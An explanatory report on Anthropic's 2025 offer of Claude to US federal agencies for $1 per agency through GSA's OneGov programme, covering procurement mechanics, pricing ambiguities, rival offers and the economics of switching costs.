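# Anthropic's $1 Offer of Claude to the US Government

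## What did Anthropic offer the US government, and when?

On 12 August 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for the rest of the federal government, announced an offer of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to federal bodies. GSA set the price at $1 per agency for up to a year. It opened the offer to all three branches of government: Congress, the courts, and the civilian departments and agencies under the president. The offer included Claude for Enterprise (now called Claude Enterprise), the version Anthropic sells to companies and other large organisations, and Claude for Government, a version for sensitive but unclassified government data. Anthropic also promised technical help with adopting Claude, and new models as it released them.

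Executive agencies could order immediately through GSA's contracts. Congress and the courts each had to approve the arrangement first, then order through their own contracts.

GSA (2025) had announced OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise at the same $1 per agency on 6 August, six days before the Claude offer, and it described both agreements as the first of their kind. Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* reported that the Claude price would last one year. A purchase guide from Carahsoft, the company through which agencies placed their orders, listed 10 August 2026 as the end of both the offer and the access. An agency that signed up in January 2026 could therefore count on only about seven months of access for its dollar. The dollar offer ultimately stayed open until the end of October 2026, with a break early that year. A 40% discount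 on usage then replaced it, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

### Anthropic and GSA

Anthropic is an AI safety and research company and a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) gives that purpose as ensuring that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Claude is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. It answers questions, summarises and drafts documents, and writes computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. Most people use it as a chatbot, but programmers can also connect their own software to it.

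Anthropic already had government customers in August 2025. Engadget's *Anthropic offers its Claude AI model to the federal government for $1* reports that the Department of Defense had awarded deals worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI earlier that summer. Anthropic also had a contract for scientific work with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and had built a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. (Claude Gov is a different product from Claude for Government.) The $1 offer went to a much larger and less specialised group of buyers, ordinary civilian government offices.

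GSA is the government's landlord and central purchasing office. At the time of the offer, it managed more than 360 million rentable square feet of property and oversaw more than $110 billion in products and services under federal contracts. In software, much of its work is negotiating prices and terms once so that other agencies, which pay for their own orders, don't have to negotiate from scratch.

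### The Schedule and OneGov

GSA's main tool for this is the Multiple Award Schedule (the Schedule), a large set of long-term, government-wide contracts through which agencies buy commercial supplies and services from pre-approved vendors. GSA negotiates with each vendor separately. Many vendors hold contracts for similar goods, and an agency orders from whichever suits it. Eligible state and local governments can also use the Schedule. GSA reported more than $52.5 billion in sales through it in the 2025 fiscal year.

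A company without its own Schedule contract can still sell to Schedule buyers through a reseller, which holds a government contract and sells other firms' products under it. Carahsoft was the reseller for the $1 offer, and agencies could not get that price through any other Schedule contract.

OneGov is a newer programme, which GSA uses to negotiate software prices once for the whole government. GSA launched it on 29 April 2025, according to a law-firm alert, *GSA Announces “OneGov Strategy” to Further Administration’s Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025). Until then, agencies negotiated separate contracts for the same software and often paid different rates for identical products, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and GSA reasons that a customer of that size should get better terms if it bargains as a single buyer. IT is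 the programme's first phase. GSA ties the programme to an April 2025 executive order that favours commercial, cost-effective products in federal contracts.

GSA also wants to use OneGov to deal directly with software makers, because it says this removes hidden margins and makes clear who is accountable for the product. The $1 offer did not fit that aim very well, since it ran through a reseller. GSA says many of the early limited-time offers use resellers as a deliberate transition while it sets up direct contracts.

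By the end of 2025 GSA had signed 19 OneGov agreements, and GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) names Anthropic among the recent partners. Many OneGov agreements take a percentage off a standard price. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), a feed of current offers, listed Adobe's document software at 70% off and Broadcom's products at up to 64% off. The flat prices of a dollar or less were for AI chatbots. The dollar offer was also shorter than the offers GSA later sought. In its year-end update, GSA asked companies to keep new offers open until at least 30 September 2027.

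### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services, whatever their price, and authorises them for government use. Cloud services run on a supplier's computers rather than the agency's own. FedRAMP has Low, Moderate and High levels, based on how much harm a breach would cause, and High is the strictest for unclassified data.

Claude for Government supported work at the FedRAMP High level when the offer opened, but as late as October 2026 Anthropic described Claude Enterprise as still in process for Moderate authorisation. Agencies that build their own tools can also use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and Anthropic reported FedRAMP High authorisation on both.

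Even with FedRAMP authorisation, an agency needs an authority to operate before it can use Claude. This is a formal decision by the agency's own officials to accept the risk of running a system. GSA's *Buy SI*, a guide for government buyers ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's newer label for AI), advises agencies to consult their IT security teams about this step and to build on an authority that another agency has granted.

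### The listing of 5 August 2025

On 5 August 2025, a week before the dollar offer, GSA announced that it had added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to the Schedule. xAI had already announced the addition of its Grok model in July, as The Hill's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic AI models added to government purchasing system* noted. GSA also invited other approved AI providers to seek a place. FedScoop reported that state and local governments gained access to the three products as well.

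The listing let federal agencies order Claude on terms GSA had already settled. Anthropic described these in *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* as "pre-negotiated pricing and terms that comply with federal acquisition regulations". Without a listing, an agency that wanted Claude would have had to find another contract that offered it or run its own procurement.

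Engadget called the Schedule "a list of approved AI vendors". GSA does vet the companies it contracts with, but the listing did not commit any agency to buy anything. An agency that wanted Claude still had to follow the ordinary ordering procedures in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, which involve obtaining quotes and documenting the purchase. GSA states explicitly in its guidance that OneGov agreements are not exempt from these procedures.

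GSA listed three rival products on the same day and left the choice to the agencies, without endorsing Claude over its competitors. Josh Gruenbaum, the commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, said that GSA was focused on models that put truthfulness and accuracy first and were free of ideological bias, but the announcement reported no test of any of the three against that standard. Security authorisation remained a separate matter for FedRAMP and each agency's own officials.

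### The policies GSA cited

GSA presented both August announcements as carrying out the Trump administration's AI policy, especially America's AI Action Plan. The White House released the plan in July 2025 along with three executive orders (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025, *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*). The plan calls for faster adoption of AI across the federal government and proposes a procurement "toolbox", managed by GSA, that would let any agency easily choose among several models while complying with privacy and transparency law. The Schedule listing was close to the toolbox the plan proposed.

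In the 12 August announcement, GSA also cited two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. The White House (2025) had publicised the memoranda that April. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, said at the time that agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

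The first memorandum, M-25-21, covers the use of AI and calls on agencies to ensure human oversight, stop or pause any high-impact AI that falls short of its minimum requirements, and publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, according to the National Law Review. High-impact AI is AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety. The 24 largest departments and agencies also had 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI and spreading its responsible use, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

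In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. One of the memorandum's three themes is a competitive American AI market. M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

### Timeline, August 2025 to November 2026

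In May 2026, the $1 Claude offer was nine months old and still open. GSA's feed of OneGov agreements dates it 7 May 2026, but the entries for Adobe, Box and Google have the same timestamp, to the minute, so that is not the date the agreements were made. The Claude entry kept the original end date of 10 August 2026, though it listed the price as $1 per user, whereas GSA had first announced $1 per agency.

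The dispute that led to the break in early 2026 reached more than one court. The dated rulings below come from a federal district court in California. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from the department's own supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

- 5 August 2025: GSA announces the addition of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the Schedule.
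- 6 August 2025: GSA and OpenAI announce ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency.
- 12 August 2025: GSA and Anthropic announce the dollar offer.
- 27 February 2026: On President Trump's directive, GSA removes Anthropic from the Schedule and from USAi.gov, its site for testing AI models.
- 26 March 2026: The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) orders a return to the status quo.
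- 3 April 2026: GSA (2026) withdraws its February announcement and restores Anthropic.
- 7 May 2026: GSA still lists the dollar offer, with an end date of 10 August.
- August 2026: FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) gives the end date as 30 September, after a first extension.
- 28 August 2026: A district judge's ruling against the ban is the subject of FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).
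- 10 September 2026: GSA announces a 50% discount on usage of ChatGPT, in place of OpenAI's $1 price.
- 17 September 2026: Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reports a second extension, to 31 October.
- 27 October 2026: GSA and Anthropic announce a 40% discount on usage of Claude.
- 31 October 2026: The dollar offer reaches its final end date.
- 25 November 2026: GSA lists Claude Enterprise at 40% off tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill usage, until January 2029.

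## What did an agency get for its dollar?

An agency that accepted the $1 offer got the Claude application for its staff for up to a year, plus some help from Anthropic setting it up. The price was almost certainly $1 for the whole agency. The deal left out Anthropic's most capable models, and probably also the programming access that agencies need to build Claude into their own software. Some of this is uncertain because GSA, Anthropic and Carahsoft, the reseller, published conflicting terms.

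### The two products

Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government differ mainly in the data that staff may enter.

Claude for Government is a separate application with FedRAMP High authorisation. Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, the purchase guide for the offer, lists the sensitive data it can handle as law enforcement data, financial, legal and regulatory data, and controlled unclassified information. The last is a government category for material that is not secret but that law or policy requires agencies to protect. According to Carahsoft's *Anthropic Solutions for the Public Sector*, the application could take in up to 500,000 tokens at once, the equivalent of hundreds of documents.

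Carahsoft listed more features for Claude Enterprise, including web search, a research mode, and connections to Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. Administrators could set permissions by role and keep logs of activity. Carahsoft also promised that Anthropic would not train its models on an agency's data. On security, it cited only SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that hold customers' data, and the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, neither of which is a US government authorisation.

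That gap had narrowed by 2026. Anthropic told public-sector customers that an outside assessor had found Claude Enterprise fit for controlled unclassified information under a federal standard. It still directed customers who needed FedRAMP authorisation to Claude for Government or to Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. Export-controlled military data could go only through Amazon's platform.

Carahsoft said Anthropic's technical support would last one year, but neither Carahsoft nor GSA said how many hours or staff Anthropic would provide.

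### Who could buy

Carahsoft opened the offer to federal civilian departments and agencies and to agencies of the legislative and judicial branches. State and local governments could buy Claude through the Schedule, but only at standard prices. The offer also excluded defence contractors and federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for the government.

At least one such laboratory, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, seems to have obtained Claude through the offer. A contractor runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy. *BNL supported LLM plans* (Nilsson, 2026), an email to colleagues, quotes the laboratory's internal list of AI services, which includes Claude for Government as approved, with the notes "No cost until August 2026" and "Base models only with rate limits". The list does not name the dollar offer, but the end date and the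 limit on models both match it. The Department of Energy may have authorised the purchase, since GSA lets an agency give its contractor written permission to order through a OneGov agreement.

GSA promised Congress and the courts the same terms through their own contracts, but Carahsoft said the $1 price was available only through its Schedule contract. GSA's 2026 listing of OneGov agreements includes both the Schedule and other designated contracts, so GSA apparently intended the price to be available elsewhere too. OpenAI's $1 offer covered only the executive branch, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* pointed out.

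The Defense Department was most likely outside the offer, since both GSA and Carahsoft described the eligible executive agencies as "civilian". However, GSA also said the agreement was available to "other federal agencies", and its 2026 listing refers simply to executive branch agencies, which would include the Pentagon.

The Department of Defense already had a separate agreement, worth up to $200 million, under which Anthropic would build prototypes for national security over two years. Anthropic's announcement of the $1 offer, *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government*, mentions this agreement as earlier work, not as part of the new package.

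Security rules also made the offer a poor fit for defence work. The Defense Department grades cloud services by Impact Level, and Level 5 covers its more sensitive unclassified data. Carahsoft advertised Claude for Government at Level 5, but Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists that level only for Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms, and lists the Claude for Government application at FedRAMP High. The offer also left out the Claude Gov models, which refuse less often when given classified material, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*.

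### Per agency, per organisation or per user?

GSA announced the price as "$1 Per Agency". Carahsoft's guide lists it as "Price per organization". GSA's OneGov listing gave it as "$1 per User" in GSA's May 2026 feed, and still did that August. In its 2026 answers to customers, Anthropic called the deal "the $1/month offer" without specifying whether the dollar was for an agency or a person.

The table shows what each version would cost an agency of 10,000 people, all using Claude for a full year.

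| Price | Where it appears | Cost for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per agency | GSA's announcement | $1 |
| $1 per organisation | Carahsoft's guide | $1, or $10 if ten bureaus order separately |
| $1 per user | GSA's 2026 listing | $10,000 |
| $1 per month | Anthropic's answers to customers | $12 if per agency, $120,000 if per user |

All of these amounts are far below the list price. In 2026 Anthropic charged $60 per person per month for Claude for Government, or $7.2 million a year for 10,000 people. Claude Enterprise cost $20 per person per month, or $2.4 million a year, plus usage charges. The unit still matters to a buyer, though. An agency that pays per user has to decide who gets an account and find more money when it adds people, while one that pays $1 in total can open Claude to everyone.

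The evidence suggests that the price was $1 per agency or organisation. Carahsoft took the orders and issued the quotes, so it had the most reason to get the unit right, and its version agrees with GSA's original announcement. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the Government Accountability Office's decision on a protest against the deal, reports that the competitor who filed it, Ask Sage, also understood the offer as a "$1 unlimited annual license".

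Agencies' actions support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Alder reported in *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* that the Department of Health and Human Services had opened Claude for Government to its entire workforce in late 2025. The department did not disclose which contract it had used. Brookhaven's "no cost" would be a natural way to record a single dollar, but an office might also describe $1 per person that way.

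The per-user price is hard to dismiss as a typo, since GSA published it for months in a list that correctly gave OpenAI's price per agency and xAI's per organisation. Still, a mistake in GSA's listing is more likely than a change of unit by GSA and Anthropic when Claude returned to the Schedule in April 2026. A later edition of Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative* still quoted a price per organisation after the end date had moved to 30 September. The contract's price list would settle the matter, but GAO's decision refers to that list without quoting the unit.

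Pricing may have been uncertain at first. On 5 August 2025, a week before the announcement, a source close to Anthropic told Axios (2025) that the price could vary by customer or agency, and that the government did not yet know about the offer.

A smaller ambiguity is whether the dollar bought both products or one. GSA wrote that each agency would get Claude Enterprise "and" Claude for Government. The reseller Carahsoft's web page for the offer, *OneGov Initiative*, uses "or" and lists a price per organisation for each product, so an agency that wanted both may have owed $2. In its 2026 answers, Anthropic described the deal as covering only Claude for Government, which contradicts its own announcement and both editions of Carahsoft's guide.

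### Which models were included

GSA and Anthropic promised agencies "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones available, with continuous updates. Carahsoft repeated the promise in its guide, but also wrote there that agencies would have access to "Haiku and Sonnet base models only."

At the time, Anthropic sold Claude in three tiers. Haiku was the smallest, fastest and cheapest, Sonnet was the mid-sized model for general use, and Opus was the largest, most capable and most expensive to run. Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, a week before the dollar offer. Carahsoft's limit excluded Opus, the tier that most people would have taken "frontier models" to mean.

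Carahsoft probably used "base" to mean the standard Haiku and Sonnet models without paid extras. AI researchers use "base model" differently, for a model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that makes it useful as an assistant. No agency would want that as a chatbot.

The restriction looks real, since Carahsoft stated it separately for each product on its web page and kept it in the guide when the offer was extended. Brookhaven's list of services had the same limit, which suggests that buyers heard about it when they ordered. The restriction seems to have come from the dollar offer rather than the software. Anthropic told public-sector customers in 2026 that it updated Claude for Government with its latest commercial models, so an agency paying full price could presumably get more from the same application.

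The promise and the restriction are compatible in a narrow sense, because an agency with access to Sonnet would get each new Sonnet as Anthropic released it, and GSA never said which models it meant by "frontier". But an official who read only GSA's announcement would have expected Opus. GSA was more precise about the other companies' chatbots. In its listings, it specified 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models for ChatGPT and named the two Grok models that agencies would get from xAI.

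### Programming access, Claude Code and usage limits

The dollar offer almost certainly did not cover the application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's own software send text to Claude and receive the reply. An agency might use the API to sort thousands of public comments on a proposed rule. Carahsoft's guide mentions an API only in a list of things that Claude Enterprise can connect to. Anthropic told government buyers that the API was available through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, separately from the Claude for Government application. Those platforms typically charge for each token, so the bill would grow with use.

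Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and changing software, is not in the offer's published terms either. For most of the offer period, Claude for Government did not include it, and agencies that needed a FedRAMP-authorised version had to run it through Amazon or Google. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), Claude Code was released in Claude for Government as a public beta on 7 July 2026, along with Cowork, a tool that drafts memos and presentations by working directly with the files on a user's computer.

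By then, the $1 offer was about a month from its original end date. Anthropic did not mention it in that announcement, and instead described a paid arrangement in which agencies buy seats for staff and then buy usage in fixed amounts, with a hard cap on the total. An agency on the $1 price probably had to pay extra for the new tools, if it could get them at all.

Ask Sage called ordinary chat "unlimited", which describes the number of people who could use Claude better than the amount each person could use it. Brookhaven expected rate limits, which restrict how much someone can ask of Claude in a given period. Anthropic's full-price version of Claude for Government worked similarly in 2026. The monthly fee covered usage up to a limit, and someone who reached it would have to wait, but the agency would not be charged more.

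It is less certain whether the dollar covered tokens for Claude Enterprise, because that product's standard 2026 price included a charge for them. GSA and Carahsoft published no token charge for the dollar offer and no figure for a usage limit on either product. A careful buyer would have wanted the quote to state any token charge and any usage limit.

### The contract behind the offer

Anthropic made the offer through Carahsoft's existing Schedule contract, number 47QSWA18D008F. Carahsoft's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule Price List* shows that the contract runs from August 2018 to August 2028 and covers software and cloud services, among other things. More than 300 other companies sell their products through the same contract.

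GSA put Claude on sale at $1 by changing this contract twice. In July 2025, modification PS-1133 added Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government to the products Carahsoft could sell. GSA made the addition public on 5 August. Modification PS-1178 then revised Carahsoft's price list so that agencies could get Claude for $1 for one year.

GSA therefore held no new competition for the dollar offer and awarded no new contract, which became central when Ask Sage protested. GSA agreed on a price with Carahsoft, and each agency then placed its own order. Anthropic could also sell Claude directly to agencies, but not for $1.

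### How an agency ordered

A civilian agency in the executive branch had to go through roughly these steps:

1. The agency made contact. Anthropic asked the leaders of eligible departments and agencies to email its public-sector team, while Carahsoft gave buyers its own address for quotes.
2. Officials decided what they wanted Claude for. In the guidance it had online in February 2026, GSA advised agencies to start from a specific problem and test a product with a small group first. It also told them to involve their senior officials for information technology, AI, data, security and privacy.
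3. Contracting staff followed the usual ordering procedures for the Schedule, in subpart 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and any approval rules of the agency's own.
4. The agency placed its order with Carahsoft under the Schedule contract.
5. The agency's security officials decided whether to grant an authority to operate. GSA's guidance required cloud products to have FedRAMP authorisation or to be in the process of getting it, which left room for Claude Enterprise. For Claude for Government, officials could ask FedRAMP for the documents behind its authorisation and base their own review on those.
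6. The agency set up accounts and opened Claude to its staff, with Anthropic's technical support if it wanted it.

Agencies did not all follow the same order, and some could begin the security review before they bought anything. The paperwork and the review could easily take more effort than one would expect for a $1 purchase. Brookhaven's IT division was still "procuring and onboarding" Claude for Government in early 2026, about five months after the offer opened. The laboratory had approved the product, but the tentative date for staff to start using it had slipped from January to March. GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule on 27 February, before staff were due to get access.

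## Why would a company sell its product for a dollar?

Anthropic said it charged $1 to remove a cost barrier for federal workers. Outsiders mostly thought the company was accepting a loss now to win paid contracts later. Both explanations could be true. The second fits the economics of switching costs and the way Microsoft had sold security software to the federal government a few years earlier, but the evidence for it in Anthropic's case is circumstantial.

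### The reasons Anthropic and GSA gave

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that AI was already proving useful in private companies and that federal workers should have the same tools. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said wider access to Claude would help the country "maintain our competitive advantage". Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the government "shouldn't have to choose between capability and affordability". Anthropic also said it hoped other companies would take similar steps, which suggests that taking customers from them was not its only aim. But this is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already made the same offer.

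GSA wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, a goal of the AI Action Plan. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum also described OneGov as "opening the door for America's best AI companies", so GSA was fairly open about the sellers having something to gain. Lawrence Hale, who leads GSA's work on IT purchasing, said in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* that GSA had deliberately put time limits on the early deals to lower the barrier to entry, and that the deals let agencies explore new tools at low risk.

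All this explains why GSA would want a low price, but not really why Anthropic would go as low as $1, when a large discount would also have lowered the barrier. Giving Claude away also costs more than giving away most software, because Anthropic has to pay for the computing power each answer uses.

### The reasons outsiders gave

The most common explanation was that Anthropic hoped the discount would help it win later contracts. On the day of the announcement, Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) described Anthropic and OpenAI as betting that nearly free deals would turn into profitable ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches $1 Claude AI Deal to U.S. Government* (2025), relaying a Reuters report, also presented the discounts as a way to secure federal contracts. Shadid, in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*, compared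 the strategy to that of the data-analysis company Palantir and the rocket company SpaceX, which he said had used cheap pilot projects to win long-term government work.

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop, "They're trying to lock me into their product." He predicted that the companies would raise the price once agencies had built their work around the tools.

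These are inferences from the price, and Anthropic's rivals provide better evidence. xAI's agreement included an upgrade path to subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits. According to FedScoop, Google's page at Carahsoft stated that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. An OpenAI spokesperson said OneGov had "helped jump-start partnerships" and enabled agencies to plan for continued use. Anthropic was selling to the same customers on nearly the same terms, so it probably also hoped that agencies would keep using its product and eventually pay more for it.

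Another explanation is that Anthropic was matching OpenAI. The Claude offer came six days after OpenAI's, at the same price, and GSA had publicly encouraged other AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead". However, Anthropic seems to have already planned some kind of discount. GSA announced Anthropic's Schedule listing the day before OpenAI's deal. Anthropic's notice about the listing promised agencies "unique pricing", and a source close to the company described an offer to Axios that day. OpenAI may therefore have influenced Anthropic's choice of $1, but it probably didn't give Anthropic the idea of a discount.

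Companies can also learn from a large group of new users. xAI's cofounder Ross Nordeen said his company wanted to "deeply understand the needs of our government". Anthropic's announcement didn't mention a similar aim, so it is a guess that Anthropic had one. Carahsoft promised that Anthropic would not train its models on agency data, at least in Claude Enterprise, which limits what Anthropic could have learned. It could still have seen which problems agencies brought to its support staff and how much they used Claude. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected AI companies to base their renewal prices on usage during the promotional period.

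The last motive outsiders suggested was goodwill in Washington. FedScoop noted that the deals came after technology executives had spent months trying to improve their relations with the Trump White House. In GSA's announcements, OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Perplexity's Aravind Srinivas all mentioned President Trump by name, but Amodei and Ramasamy didn't. If Anthropic did hope to win goodwill, it gained little, since GSA removed the company from the Schedule on the president's directive about six months later.

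### The rival offers

Several other companies made OneGov offers for AI products in the months after Anthropic's. The table compares the main offers of chatbots and AI assistants at $1 or less, using the terms GSA first announced.

| Company | Announced (2025) | Price | Length | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August | $1 per agency | One year | ChatGPT Enterprise, with 60 days' unlimited use of advanced models, and training |
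| Anthropic | 12 August | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government, with technical support |
| Google | 21 August | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 | Gemini models, enterprise search, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool and ready-made AI agents |
| Microsoft | 2 September | Free | Up to 12 months | Copilot, an AI assistant for Microsoft's office software, for agencies with its G5 licence |
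| xAI | 25 September | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, with engineers to help set them up |
| Perplexity | 19 November | $0.25 per agency | 18 months | Enterprise Pro for Government, a search and drafting tool that runs several companies' models |

FedScoop observed that prices seemed to fall with each deal as the companies "edged one another out". The companies were competing, but such small differences in price can't have mattered to buyers. xAI's offer cost an agency five cents less than Google's. Between November 2025 and February 2026, a civilian agency could have ordered all five of the priced chatbots for a total of $3.14.

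The lower prices were mostly good for publicity. GSA (2025) advertised xAI's as the "lowest price and longest duration to date". The more useful competition was over other terms. GSA said Google's tools would come with built-in security features and let federal workers create their own AI agents, while xAI offered 18 months and dedicated engineers. GSA (2025) bought Perplexity's product directly from the company, without a reseller, and agencies could use it to reach models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Perplexity's own. GSA was pushing for longer terms too. As MeriTalk reported, its officials said in September that they were trying to stretch the short agreements so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure". (An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is here the company that makes the software.)

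After OpenAI offered its chatbot for $1, any rival charging its normal price would have been asking a large agency to pay millions of dollars more. Anthropic might have needed a token price just to be considered, whatever it hoped to earn later.

Microsoft, by contrast, used a free year of Copilot partly to sell G5, the more expensive of two government licences for its office software. Only agencies that already paid for G5 could get the free year. GSA (2025) also announced discounts on the combined package for later years. By May 2026, GSA was listing 70% off the cost of upgrading to G5 from the cheaper licence, G3.

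### The economics of switching costs

A switching cost is the money, time or retraining a customer needs to move to another supplier. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) describe it in their research survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, as an investment in the current seller that the customer would have to repeat with a new one. The investment might be in equipment, learning to use the product or setting up the relationship, and some of the cost may be psychological. An agency that replaced Claude might have to do another security review, retrain its staff and rebuild any routines that relied on it. Economists call it lock-in when these costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

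Paul Klemperer, an Oxford economist, worked out in the 1980s how switching costs affect prices. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), he showed that the prospect of later profits makes companies compete hard for market share while a market is young. In a companion paper, *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (1987), he found that prices are lower early on because the customers companies win then are valuable later.

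Farrell and Klemperer give a simple version with two identical companies, one customer and two periods. The companies can't commit in the first period to a price for the second. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching companies costs the customer s.

In the second period, the rival is willing to sell at cost, c₂, but the customer would also have to pay s to switch. The current supplier can therefore charge just under c₂ + s and keep the customer, for a profit of about s. In the first period, both companies expect that profit, so they undercut each other to win the customer until the first price falls to c₁ − s, where the initial loss cancels the later profit.

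The first price is below cost and the second is above it, but the customer pays c₁ + c₂ in total, the same as if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer write that there is "nothing predatory" about the low first price. In this version, the total is the same whether or not the customer expects the increase, because competition between the sellers lowers the first price enough to offset it.

The formula gives a price of zero when s equals c₁, that is, when leaving would cost the customer as much as the free period cost the seller. If leaving cost more than that, the seller would be willing to pay the customer to sign up. Companies rarely give cash to a government agency, but free help with installation has a similar effect, and both Anthropic and xAI offered it.

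Farrell and Klemperer point out that a very low price can attract customers who never intend to pay later. Sellers may also spend their expected profits on marketing instead of better deals, and buyers may use too much of the product while it is cheap and too little once it is expensive. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) reported that switching costs raise companies' overall profits in most theoretical models, so the early bargain doesn't fully make up for the later price. He acknowledged that there was little convincing empirical evidence on this.

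Some evidence suggests that switching costs affect federal computer purchases. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, studied agencies' mainframe purchases in the 1970s. Agencies were likely to choose a supplier they already used, even after he controlled for other influences, and they considered whether a new system was compatible with their old one.

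GSA has dealt with this problem before. In the late 1970s, agencies complained that it ignored "conversion costs" when choosing between computer suppliers, according to Cabral and Greenstein (*Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, 1989). When the government ignores these costs, the existing supplier can't rely on its position and has to bid lower, but the government sometimes pays for an expensive move. Cabral and Greenstein modelled this trade-off and judged the arguments for counting conversion costs insufficient.

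### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an AI company spends $100 a year to serve each user at an agency. It gives the agency the first year free, then charges $300 per user per year for two years.

The company loses $100 on each user in the free year. It then earns $200 a year from each user who stays, or $400 over the two paid years, so it breaks even if 25% of users stay. In an agency of 10,000 people, the free year would cost the company $1 million, and 2,500 users would have to stay for both paid years to earn that back.

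This calculation ignores that money is worth less the later it arrives. It also assumes that none of the users would have paid in the first year anyway. The answer is quite sensitive to the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Earned from each user who stays | Share of users who must stay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $400 | 25% |
| Rivals' discounts push the later price down to $200 | $200 | 50% |
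| Rivals' discounts push the later price down to $150 | $100 | 100% |
| The users who stay leave after one paid year | $200 | 50% |
| The free year costs only $50 per user | $400 | 12.5% |

If rivals push the price below $150, the company can't recover its loss even if every customer stays. The rival offers made this a real possibility for Anthropic. GSA still listed Google's, xAI's and Perplexity's tools for less than a dollar on 25 November 2026, so an agency unwilling to pay for Claude had cheap alternatives.

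If users can switch easily, fewer will stay, and the company can't charge as much to those who do. If only 10% stayed at $300, it would lose $60 for every original user, or $600,000 on the agency of 10,000. If a rival sold at cost, $100 a year, the company could keep charging $300 for two years only if switching cost more than $400 per user. If switching cost $40, the company could earn at most about $40 from each user, and the free year would lose money even if nobody left.

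Chatbots look fairly easy to switch between, since people use them all by typing ordinary language. An agency that already had several would also have done much of the work needed to switch. On the other hand, Carahsoft's terms limited the offer to the Haiku and Sonnet models, which would have kept Anthropic's costs down, and unused accounts would have cost it very little. Anthropic could have made money on the offer even if few agencies stayed, but only if those that did paid well above cost.

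### Microsoft's free upgrades

Microsoft had already used this kind of pricing with the federal government. In the summer of 2021, President Biden asked large technology companies to help protect federal systems after a series of foreign cyberattacks, including one in which Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, Microsoft also gave agencies its G5 security features free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

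Microsoft's salespeople had tried for years to move agencies from G3 to G5, which cost nearly 60% more at retail. Agencies had resisted, partly because they already bought some of the same security tools from other companies. Earlier in 2021, Microsoft had offered a free trial of a single security tool, but fewer agencies took it up than it wanted. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft had the consultants work inside the agencies, get the software running and train staff to use it. Former salespeople said this would make the upgrades "sticky".

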